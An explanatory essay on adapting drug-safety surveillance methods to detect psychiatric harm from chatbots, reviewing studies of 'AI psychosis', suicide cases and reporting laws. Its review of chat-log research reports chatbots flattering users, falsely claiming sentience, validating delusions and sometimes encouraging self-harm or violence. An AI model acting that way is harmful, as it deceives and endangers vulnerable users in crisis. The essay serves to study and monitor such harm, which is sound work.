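US health authorities monitor new vaccines with a method called rapid cycle analysis, which Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, review. It grew out of a sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test required the analyst to specify the relative risk in advance, and a bad guess could delay a signal or miss it. The maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, avoids this by using whichever relative risk fits the data best. For n cases where E were expected, and n larger than E, the usual statistic is

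n ln(n / E) − (n − E)

If the old chatbot's rate predicts 3 confirmed delusions among teenagers by the end of the week, and the developer finds 9, the statistic is 3.9. The developer compares it with a threshold that accounts for every check during the planned monitoring period.

Rapid cycle analysis has detected an increased risk of seizures from a combined childhood vaccine, and US advice changed as a result. It can also raise false alarms. For a shingles vaccine, it initially showed a fivefold increase in a nerve disorder, but the increase did not last. Gandhi and colleagues explain that early recipients may be at higher risk than later ones, and the same could be true of early users of a new chatbot.

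Their review found no use of the method for medicines other than vaccines. One reason they give is that a vaccination is brief and any reactions usually follow soon after, whereas other drugs may take months or years to cause harm. Long-term chatbot use is more like taking a daily medicine, so the method would suit a sudden change after a release better than dependence that grows slowly.

MaxSPRT monitors categories that the analyst has chosen, but the analyst may not know how broad to make them. The tree-based scan tests broad and narrow categories together. *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (2003) introduced the method and used a tree of occupations to look for groups of workers who had died of the lung disease silicosis. Kulldorff, Dashevsky and colleagues later applied it to drug reactions in the records of three million health-plan members.

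In a chatbot tree, "bereaved users" might be a branch with three leaves, for those who have lost a partner, a parent or a child. If each leaf has 4 cases where 1 was expected, the formula above gives each a score of 2.5, which is weak evidence. The whole branch then has 12 cases where 3 were expected, and scores 7.6. To allow for the many overlapping categories, software creates random datasets with no real excess and records the highest score in each. A branch counts as a signal only if its score is higher than, say, 95% of these highest scores.

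*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 studies of the method, several of which used Korean spontaneous reports. It cites simulations in which small samples produced inaccurate alerts because some categories had no background cases. A developer with a few hundred reports would have the same problem.

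### Machine-learning searches for badly served users

An error slice is a subset of data on which a model does badly, and slice discovery searches for such subsets automatically. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods needed someone to have recorded the relevant categories, and often no one has. Later methods can also group examples by their text or by a model's internal representation of it. Deciding whether generated text is an error is harder than checking a classification, so *BehaviorBox* compares two models instead. A chatbot's developer could use clinicians' judgements or a classifier to mark harmful conversations.

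Groups defined by emotional state may be harder to find than groups defined by identity. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested whether an algorithm could learn to recognise slices of a collection of online comments, using human labels for the examples it was least sure about. A few hundred labels were enough for identity slices such as "female" and "Christian". For slices based on readers' reactions, such as "sad" and "disagree", accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Wording is a useful clue to identity slices but varies widely within reaction slices.

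A search over many features will also find groups that look worse off only by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes two checks. The analyst shuffles the feature labels to learn how large a difference chance can produce, then tests the groups that exceed it on fresh examples. On samples from two public benchmarks, a standard search found groups with high error rates, but the checks confirmed none of the features the researchers had chosen to test. The model may still have served some groups worse, because in simulations with similar sample sizes, the checks confirmed a real 15-point difference in error rates less than 10% of the time. A developer should therefore treat the groups a search finds as candidates, and test each one on later reports or conversations.

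### Vulnerability as a passing state

Vaccine records contain a person's age and sex, which don't change during an episode of myocarditis. But many of the users at greatest risk from a chatbot are in a temporary state, such as mania, acute grief or a suicidal crisis. Someone may be well when they open an account, ill for three weeks and well again when a relative files a report.

Sandberg and colleagues had a related problem with pregnancy. VigiBase had no single field for it, so they inferred it from the drugs, tests and descriptions in each report. Their algorithm missed some pregnant patients, who stayed in the comparison group, and at least one apparent signal concerned patients who hadn't been pregnant when they took the drug. They also inferred patients' underlying conditions. Neither pregnancy nor underlying conditions produced a signal worth announcing, but they assessed too few of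 them to conclude that such groups don't matter.

A group's share of users is also harder to define when the group is people in a temporary state. Suppose 1% of users have one three-week manic episode a year, and 10% of reports concern people in such an episode. The group is over-represented by a factor of 10 relative to the share of users who are ever manic, and by a factor of more than 170 relative to the share of user-weeks spent in mania, which is about 0.06%. The second figure better describes the risk during an episode, but calculating it requires knowing when each episode began and ended.

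Errors in a group's estimated share of users can make the group seem over-represented in reports when it is not. If 0.14% of users are manic in a given week but the developer's classifier detects only half of them, it will record the group as 0.07% of users. Relatives' reports may identify mania more reliably. If 0.14% of reports concerned manic users, the group would seem over-represented by a factor of two, although its share of reports matched its true share of users.

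The developer may also be unable to label users lawfully. European data-protection law restricts the use of health data, and an inference that a person is manic may count as health data. Even established reporting systems leave out important fields. Dai and colleagues could not test for differences in myocarditis between ethnic groups because the VAERS data did not include ethnicity.

### Small groups and people who never report

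When two groups are over-represented in reports by the same factor, the tests flag the larger one first. They needed about 350 reports in total to flag the group with 2% of users and 8% of reports, and would need about 7,300 to flag a group with 0.1% of users and 0.4% of reports. Both totals include nearly 30 reports from the group being flagged, but the smaller group's reports arrive much more slowly. The delay is shorter if the harm is highly concentrated. If the group with 0.1% of users supplied 8% of the reports, about 110 reports in total would be enough.

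A more serious problem is that the people harmed most may never report it. Some have died, and others are happy with the chatbot that is misleading them. If a group suffers harm four times as often as average but is a quarter as likely to report each harm, its share of reports equals its share of users, and the formula will not flag it however many reports are collected. The formula is still correct, because it only gives a lower bound, but the lack of a flag is not evidence that a group is safe.

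If the developer matches confirmed harms in the logs to reports, it can find differences between versions and would also learn how readily each group reports. For deaths and hospital admissions, it would need records from outside the company.

### Groups defined by how people use the chatbot

A developer can define groups without diagnosing anyone. Dai and colleagues point out that groups need not be demographic, and suggest testing batches of a medicine for manufacturing faults. A chatbot's developer could group use by model version, session length, hours of use at night, subject or whether memory was switched on. It can measure these features for every user, so it knows each group's share of use. Those shares can shift because the features change as users' lives change, but Dai and colleagues say that similar methods can handle this.

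Suppose users who have at least three night-time sessions of over four hours in a month make up 0.5% of users but file 6% of reports. Their share of reports is 12 times their share of users, so if they report harm at most three times as readily as the average user, their risk of harm is at least four times the average. The developer could suggest that these users take a break without deciding which of them are ill.

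The developer would have to measure these features before the harm began. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a secret mission may start writing to it all night, so heavy use may be a result of the delusion. If the developer grouped users by how much they used the chatbot in the month of the crisis, the heavy-use group would contain many harmed users partly because the harm had increased their use. Measuring use in the month before would avoid some of this bias, but relatives often don't know when the trouble started.

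Comparing people with themselves over time can also account for some differences between users. *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* describes a form of the tree-based scan that compares periods soon after vaccination with other periods for the same people. This removes the effect of anything fixed, such as sex or a lifelong condition. A developer could compare the weeks after a user received a new version of the chatbot with that user's other weeks. But this doesn't remove the effect of temporary states, such as mania, which may begin in the same week that a person starts using the chatbot heavily.

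### What relatives and clinicians could add

Reports from relatives and clinicians would partly make up for users' silence, and a psychiatrist could add a diagnosis and a date of onset, neither of which is in the logs. Such reports are probably the best way to learn about harm to people with psychosis.

Accepting reports from relatives would change who is over-represented, however. Someone is more likely to file a report about a teenager who lives with attentive parents than about an isolated adult with the same symptoms. If the register didn't record who sent each report, teenagers might seem to be at greater risk because more people watch over them. Recording the reporter's relationship to the user would let analysts test reports from users, relatives and clinicians separately.

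Even with a clinician's diagnosis, the developer still doesn't know what share of its users have that condition. For vaccines, Dai and colleagues took these shares from separate government vaccination data. A chatbot developer could estimate them with a confidential survey, without labelling individual accounts. If 1% of 20,000 respondents said they had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, the 95% interval would run from about 0.86% to 1.14%, which is precise enough for these tests. But people in crisis are unlikely to answer surveys, so a survey would estimate long-term diagnoses better than passing states.

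## Whether the chatbot caused the harm

A group can file far more than its share of reports, or a new version can draw an excess of them, without the chatbot having harmed anyone. There are two separate causal questions: whether using a chatbot raises a person's risk of a crisis, such as psychosis or a suicide attempt, and whether a particular behaviour of the model, such as confirming a delusion, makes an existing crisis worse. A chatbot could comfort most lonely people and leave the overall rate of crises unchanged, but still deepen the delusions of a few who were already ill.

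### The case for coincidence

Suicide and psychosis are rare for any one person but common among hundreds of millions of people. About 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization figure in Fortune (2025). In a world population of 8.2 billion, that is 8.8 per 100,000. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 900 million. If those users die by suicide at the world's average rate, the expected number of deaths is

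900,000,000 × 8.8 / 100,000 ≈ 79,000 a year, or about 1,500 a week

even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. Sam Altman reached the same weekly figure by assuming that 10% of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide each week use ChatGPT. The true number may be higher or lower, since users differ from the rest of the world in age and country. The argument also applies to psychosis. If 25 people in 100,000 had a first psychotic episode each year (a figure chosen for illustration), 225,000 of them would be ChatGPT users.

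Many of these people will have told the chatbot about their troubles. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health. The chatbot may therefore appear to have caused a death that follows weeks of despairing messages, when the person was already in despair before the conversations began.

People in crisis may also be more likely than others to use a chatbot heavily. A product can seem harmful because people already at risk are more likely to use it, an error that drug-safety researchers call confounding by indication. Suppose 2% of people have a 10% chance of a crisis in a given year, and everyone else has a 0.1% chance. If 20% of the high-risk people but only 10% of the others use a chatbot heavily, heavy users will have about 1.8 times as many crises per person as people who don't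 use it heavily, even if the chatbot has no effect.

Some clinicians also doubt that there is much to explain. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous recalls that when he read about "AI psychosis" in the news, he expected a wave of patients in his clinic, but it never came.

These are good reasons not to infer harm from the number of known cases, but weaker reasons to think there is no harm. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 790 more people would die each year, but the total is known too roughly for anyone to detect a 1% change in either direction. A clinic that treats 200 people with psychosis a year would see only 20 more if the number of cases rose by 10%. The arithmetic also doesn't account for what the chatbot wrote, because coincidence can explain why someone talked to a chatbot before a crisis but not why the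 chatbot encouraged them.

### Where the published cases come from

The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. Between August 2025 and February 2026 the group collected 237 responses through a form on its website. The researchers discarded duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Pairs of clinicians then coded each account.

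They found that 102 accounts (55%) clearly described delusional beliefs, and the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of these. The most common belief was that the AI was conscious. Social isolation appeared in 57% of all accounts, relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%. Four accounts described a death by suicide. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68% of cases, which may only reflect its popularity.

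Everyone who filled in the form already suspected the chatbot. The version for relatives included the question "What is the type of harm caused?" but no question about earlier diagnoses. Among people reporting their own experience, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% in the relatives' accounts, so the overall figure of 32% is probably too low. The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 45% of cases, but their chance-corrected agreement on this was only 0.35.

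Most of the 86 accounts that gave a start date for the harm put it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic update and ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats that April, but also that use was growing. The form's opening in August could also explain the dates, because it would mostly attract people whose troubles were recent. The researchers treat their results as an early signal and say the results don't show how common the harm is or what caused it.

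Chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from 19 users who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from those users' families. They advertised for volunteers, received some logs through the Human Line Project, and met other participants through journalists. A language model labelled every message using a set of 28 codes, and agreed with the human majority on 78% of the labels the researchers checked.

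More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in the conversation may have become romantic.

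All 19 logs contained signs of delusion because Moore and colleagues had excluded those that did not. They had no comparable logs from people who stayed well, so they could not tell whether sycophancy was more common in the harmful conversations. They had no official diagnoses, and they acknowledge that their sample is small and limited to people willing to come forward. Some of the same people may also have contributed to the survey, so the two sets of findings may not be fully independent.

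*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 (57%) concerned a suicide, compared with 2% in the Human Line Project's accounts. The difference probably has more to do with what journalists choose to cover than with what chatbots do. Many of the articles followed lawsuits, which give reporters named people and transcripts.

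Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned other explanations for what had happened, and just one relied mainly on police or medical documents. Chung and colleagues checked none of the cases independently. They warn that their percentages describe news coverage, not the risk to users.

### What psychiatric records add

Medical records avoid some of this selection, because patients do not have to blame a chatbot to appear in them. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 patients, most often by strengthening delusions. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots,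 so the search probably missed many cases of both kinds. The lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, considers chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, but his team says the study does not prove a causal link.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States, covering December 2022 to April 2026. It found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes contained relevant mentions of AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis" and that 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with a chatbot. This last group supports the sceptics, because people have long had delusions about new technology and can have them without using it.

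Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other groups. This might mean that chatbots can help bring on psychosis, or that people in a first episode are younger and use chatbots more. In 18 of the 28, the raters thought the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing problem. Most cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but more than half of the study period also fell after that release, and chatbot use was growing throughout.

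Neither study compares these patients with similar people who did not become ill. Researchers could ask patients with a first psychotic episode how much they used chatbots in the month before their symptoms began, and compare their answers with those of patients of the same age and sex who came to hospital for another reason. If the patients with psychosis had used chatbots more, that would be better evidence of a link, although early symptoms might still have led them to use chatbots more.

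### Whether using a chatbot raises a person's risk

Surveys cannot settle whether a chatbot caused harm, because people choose how much to use it. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. In *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026), by contrast, active users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, reported better health than people who had registered but were not active. The first result could arise because depressed people turn to chatbots, and the second because healthier people are better at sticking with an app.

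Following people over time helps somewhat in establishing cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with other people. But only 37% of the users answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for the dropouts depends on assumptions about people the researchers could not observe.

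Random assignment removes confounding by indication, because chance decides who gets what. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. On average, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not rule out other explanations for these changes, such as the season.

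The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But Fang and colleagues did not randomise time spent, and although they adjusted for initial loneliness, people whose lives got worse during the month may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The advantage of voice over text is also less certain than it seems, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assigned mode had affected. This adjustment can reintroduce the kind of bias that randomisation removes.

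In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty of these services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. The two-week group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

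Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they described their social lives. The benefit was no greater for people who used AI for longer each day, which gives some reason to doubt that heavy use made people lonely in the earlier trial. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the results may not apply to people who use it for comfort.

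Other trials found no harm, or found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which a generative therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than a waiting list did. Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found similar short-term benefits for depression and anxiety.

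The benefits deserve as much weight as the findings of harm, and the therapy trials are stronger evidence than any collection of cases. But they tested chatbots built or adapted for treatment, and comparison with a waiting list shows only whether using a chatbot is better than waiting for treatment. According to the meta-analysis, the trials also did not systematically monitor adverse events. Even careful monitoring would probably miss a rare harm, as it does in trials of new medicines. A chatbot could therefore reduce average depression in every trial and still cause a few psychotic episodes among millions of users.

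### Whether a model's behaviour makes a crisis worse

Researchers can test the effect of a chatbot's behaviour by giving people a chatbot and varying how it responds. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,364 people over three weeks. A control group had no chatbot. The others discussed personal problems every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them.

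People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than people with the neutral one. They were less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 versus 5.70, but spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These results are good evidence that sycophancy itself can have a small harmful effect that users do not object to. But the participants were a cross-section of Americans, so the trial does not show how sycophancy affects someone who is becoming psychotic.

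Moore and colleagues checked by hand 69 messages from the chat logs in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's pain after 66% of these messages and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. The paper gives inconsistent figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbots encouraged violence after 82 messages about violence towards others.

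These replies were plainly bad, but the logs don't show how often such a reply turns a survivable crisis into a fatal one. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that replacing one bad reply improved the chatbot's later replies, but they used simulated patients, so their test also couldn't show whether the change would help a real one.

### Judging a single case

When a drug company receives a report, its staff often use a fixed list of questions to judge whether the drug was responsible. The best known is the Naranjo scale of 1981, which has ten questions. Five of them adapt fairly naturally to chatbots:

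| Question about the drug | Yes | No | Version for a chatbot and a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Did the delusion begin after the conversations did? |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | Did it fade when the user stopped, before other treatment could work? |
| Did it return when the patient restarted? | +2 | −1 | Did it return when the user went back to the chatbot? |
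| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Was there earlier illness, drug use, lost sleep or bereavement? |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 | 0 | Did it deepen as sessions became longer? |

An unknown answer scores 0. A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means it probably did, 1 to 4 means it possibly did, and 0 or less means the link is doubtful.

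Suppose someone develops a delusion after weeks of conversation, gets worse as the sessions lengthen and recovers after stopping. These answers score 4. If there is no other plausible cause, the total is 6 and the chatbot is a probable cause. If the person had also stopped sleeping after a bereavement, the total is 3 and the chatbot is only a possible cause. The verdict can depend on facts that published cases often omit. More than half of the articles Chung and colleagues reviewed did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness.

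Recovery after stopping is also ambiguous, because people often stop using the chatbot when they enter hospital and start medication. Transcripts partly make up for this. Unlike a blood test, a transcript can show whether the user or the chatbot introduced a belief, and how the chatbot responded when the user expressed doubt. A scale for chatbots should award points for this kind of evidence.

Assessors should also score the onset and the worsening of an illness separately. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks of medication he had improved little, and he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His chatbot use escalated too late to have caused the delusion, but it might have helped sustain it. The increased use might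 equally have been a symptom of an illness that the medication had not controlled. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians likewise concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

### Comparing people with themselves

The self-controlled case series uses only people who had the event, and compares the weeks when each person was exposed with the same person's other weeks. As in the vaccine scan that compares people with themselves, fixed traits cannot confound the result. If everyone has the same number of exposed weeks, the rate ratio is

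(cases in exposed weeks / number of exposed weeks) / (cases in other weeks / number of other weeks)

Suppose 100 users are hospitalized with mania during one year, and each had eight weeks of heavy chatbot use and 44 other weeks. If 30 of them fell ill in a heavy-use week, the ratio of the weekly rates of illness is (30/8) / (70/44), or 2.4, so heavy use would seem to more than double the risk.

The researchers have to decide how long the risk lasts after exposure begins. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, so an eight-week window would be reasonable for a sudden change but too short for dependence that develops slowly.

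The method's main weakness here is reverse causation, since the mania may cause the heavy use. If 15 of the 30 people were already becoming manic before their heavy use began, those cases belong with the unexposed weeks. The ratio is then (15/8) / (85/44), or 0.97, and the apparent effect disappears. The standard method is also unsuitable for suicide, because it assumes that the event does not end observation. Statisticians have developed versions that deal with this, but these versions need further assumptions.

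### Using a model update as an experiment

Reverse causation is less of a problem if the exposure is something that users don't choose. A developer decides when to release a new version, and if it reaches some places before others, researchers can treat the delay as a natural experiment. One possible design is:

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Exposure | The new version, for the first eight weeks after it reaches a region |
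| Outcome | Hospital admissions for psychosis or mania, per 100,000 users |
| Comparison | A region that keeps the old version for those eight weeks |
| Main threat | Another change that affects admissions in only one of the regions |

Researchers would also count admissions in the eight weeks before the release. If admissions per 100,000 users rose from 4.0 to 5.2 in the first region and from 4.0 to 4.4 in the second, the estimated effect of the update would be 1.2 − 0.4, or 0.8 per 100,000. A before-and-after comparison in the first region alone would put the effect at 1.2. Background trends can be large over longer periods. *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* (Stokel-Walker, 2025) reports that the share of people in the UK aged 16 to 64 with a common mental health problem rose from 15.5% in 1993 to 22.6% in 2024, a period mostly before ChatGPT.

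The comparison fails if, for example, newspapers in the first region run stories about the new version and doctors there start diagnosing more cases. Randomly choosing which accounts receive the update would solve this, because both groups would live in the same places and see the same doctors. But someone would then have to link accounts to medical records, with the users' consent or under strict legal safeguards.

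A random release would also need many users. If 25 in 100,000 users have a first psychotic episode each year, about 3.8 in 100,000 will have one in eight weeks. By the same formula as for an A/B test, detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% power takes about 610,000 users in each group, and detecting a 20% increase takes about 11 million in each. The largest developers have enough users for either, but few health systems could supply records for 22 million people.

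OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a poor natural experiment, because it reached everyone almost at once, lasted only days and came in the same month as ChatGPT's new memory feature. Withdrawing a feature from only some users would be more informative. Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the change, although some teenagers would lie about their age or move to another chatbot, and losing a companion might itself cause distress.

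Comparing two versions of a chatbot cannot show whether using one is riskier than using none, because both groups use one. It can help with the question of existing crises if researchers count relapses among people with an earlier diagnosis separately from first episodes. But an update usually changes several behaviours at once, so it may be unclear which one caused the harm.

A more precise test would change one behaviour in conversations with people who are already in crisis. A developer could not ethically assign such people to a chatbot that confirms their delusions, but it could randomise an improvement. When its classifier flagged a possible delusion, half of the consenting users would get the current style of reply and half would get one that clinicians expected to be safer. A month later, the developer could ask both groups about their sleep, their beliefs and whether they had sought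 help. False alarms would shrink the measured difference. If only 12% of the flagged users were delusional, and the safer reply led an extra 10% of those to seek help, the groups would differ by 1.2 percentage points.

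## Who should hold the data and when a signal should lead to action

A good study of whether a chatbot causes psychosis or suicide needs records from both the developer and a health service. The developer knows how many people used each version but seldom learns which of them were hospitalized. Hospitals and families know what happened to particular people, but not how many others used the same version and stayed well.

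Suppose hospitals in one region admit 40 people with psychosis or mania whose notes mention the same chatbot. The developer knows that two million people in the region had the new version and two million had the old one. Neither side can calculate each version's admission rate on its own. If they match their records and find that 28 of the patients had the new version and 12 had the old one, the rates are 1.4 and 0.6 admissions per 100,000 users. An independent body could do the matching so that neither side sees the other's records. Both would send it identifiers scrambled in the same way, and it would release only the totals.

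### Publication, reporting or access

In October 2025, OpenAI voluntarily published figures on distressed users as shares of its weekly users, which none of the current reporting laws would have produced. Voluntary publication also lets a company publish quickly and improve its definitions without waiting for a legislature. But the company can stop at any time, and publishing bad news brings it headlines that competitors avoid by staying silent.

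Mandatory reports to a regulator remove that disadvantage, and common definitions would let the regulator compare companies. The main objection is that a badly chosen measure rewards companies for not looking for harm. Suppose two chatbots each have 100,000 users in crisis, and one detects 90% of them while the other detects 50%. If the law requires a count of detected crises, the safer company looks worse because it reports 90,000 and the other reports 50,000.

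Secure access would let outside researchers check a company's classifiers and investigate questions that reporting forms do not cover. They would work on records without names, inside a controlled system, and take away only results that someone had checked for private details. The objection is privacy, since conversations are hard to anonymise and users did not write them for researchers.

There are less intrusive options. The support group that supplied some of the chat logs to Moore and colleagues obtained users' consent and had identifiers removed before the researchers saw the logs. Moore and colleagues have also released their labelling tool. A developer could run it on a random sample of its own logs and publish the totals, which would show whether sycophancy is more common in harmful conversations than in ordinary ones.

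California came close to requiring a limited form of access. *SB 1119* (2026), a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, examined a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. That version of the bill would have given qualified researchers anonymised, aggregated data from safety audits, let people who reported incidents read other people's reports, and required the state's Attorney General to publish a yearly report. The final law contains none of these provisions. The bill's successive summaries, collected by CalMatters (2026), show that legislators also dropped a requirement for auditors to send every full report to the Attorney General.

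### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no reporting law in the table requires a company to state how many people used its chatbot.

| Rule | Applies from | Is a general chatbot covered? | Number of users? | Subgroup data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 or later in practice | Usually not | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, if its model poses "systemic risk" | Not required | The victim or affected group in each incident |
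| California's SB 243 | July 2027 for annual reports | Probably | Excluded | Excluded |
| California's SB 1119 | July 2027, with audits by January 2029 | Probably, for users under 18 | Not required | Not required |
| US medical-device rules | Already in force | Not unless its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment | Not required | Each patient's age and sex |

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if someone has died. High-risk systems are those with listed uses, such as recruitment, or those built into regulated products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not Article 73 itself. The reporting duty therefore has little to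 apply to until those rules start. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Article 55 matters more for chatbots. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models and probably include those behind the largest chatbots. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health. The deadline runs from when a company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

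A report under the code must describe the harm, the chain of events and the model's role. The final report adds a root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses. The AI Office could therefore learn that a chatbot had harmed a bereaved user, but not whether bereaved users suffer such harm more often than others. The code also requires companies to look for incidents in media reports, social media and research, so a company can't avoid the duty by not reading its logs. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. British ministers gave doctors a similar assurance when they set up the Yellow Card Scheme.

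The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* names ChatGPT, which has many other uses, as a chatbot the law covers. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may include "only" this information, so a company that wanted to give its number of users or a breakdown by age would have to publish them elsewhere. Without those figures, a rise in referrals could mean more users, more distress or a better detector.

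SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") became law on 10 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must also give the public a way to report incidents to them, and the Attorney General must open a separate complaints channel by 2028. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. This rule could preserve the transcripts investigators need to judge a single case. Independent auditors will check compliance every two years, but the public will see only a high-level summary of their findings.

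Illinois bill *SB3261* (2026) would create a broader reporting channel, letting companies and members of the public report chatbot safety incidents to the state's Attorney General. The bill went to a Senate committee in February 2026.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat illness, so its rules leave out general chatbots. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an FDA advisory committee has been considering how to oversee generative AI for mental health. The paper also reviews 21 studies of chatbots built for this purpose and finds little systematic monitoring of adverse events. FDA regulation of these products would therefore add the most if it required such monitoring before and after approval.

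A useful mandatory report could be short, with a company stating for each version and age band the number of users, the number of conversations its classifier flagged, how many flags in a random sample were real, and an estimate of how many cases the classifier missed. Without the last two figures, a company could look safer because its detector was worse.

### From a signal to a decision

When drug regulators receive a signal, they first check that the reports are genuine, separate and detailed enough to justify more work. They then prioritise the signal by how severe the harm is, how many people are exposed and whether the harm is preventable. Next, they assess the signal by comparing the reports with trials, medical records and other evidence. They normally decide what to do after this assessment, but they can impose temporary restrictions earlier if the danger is urgent.

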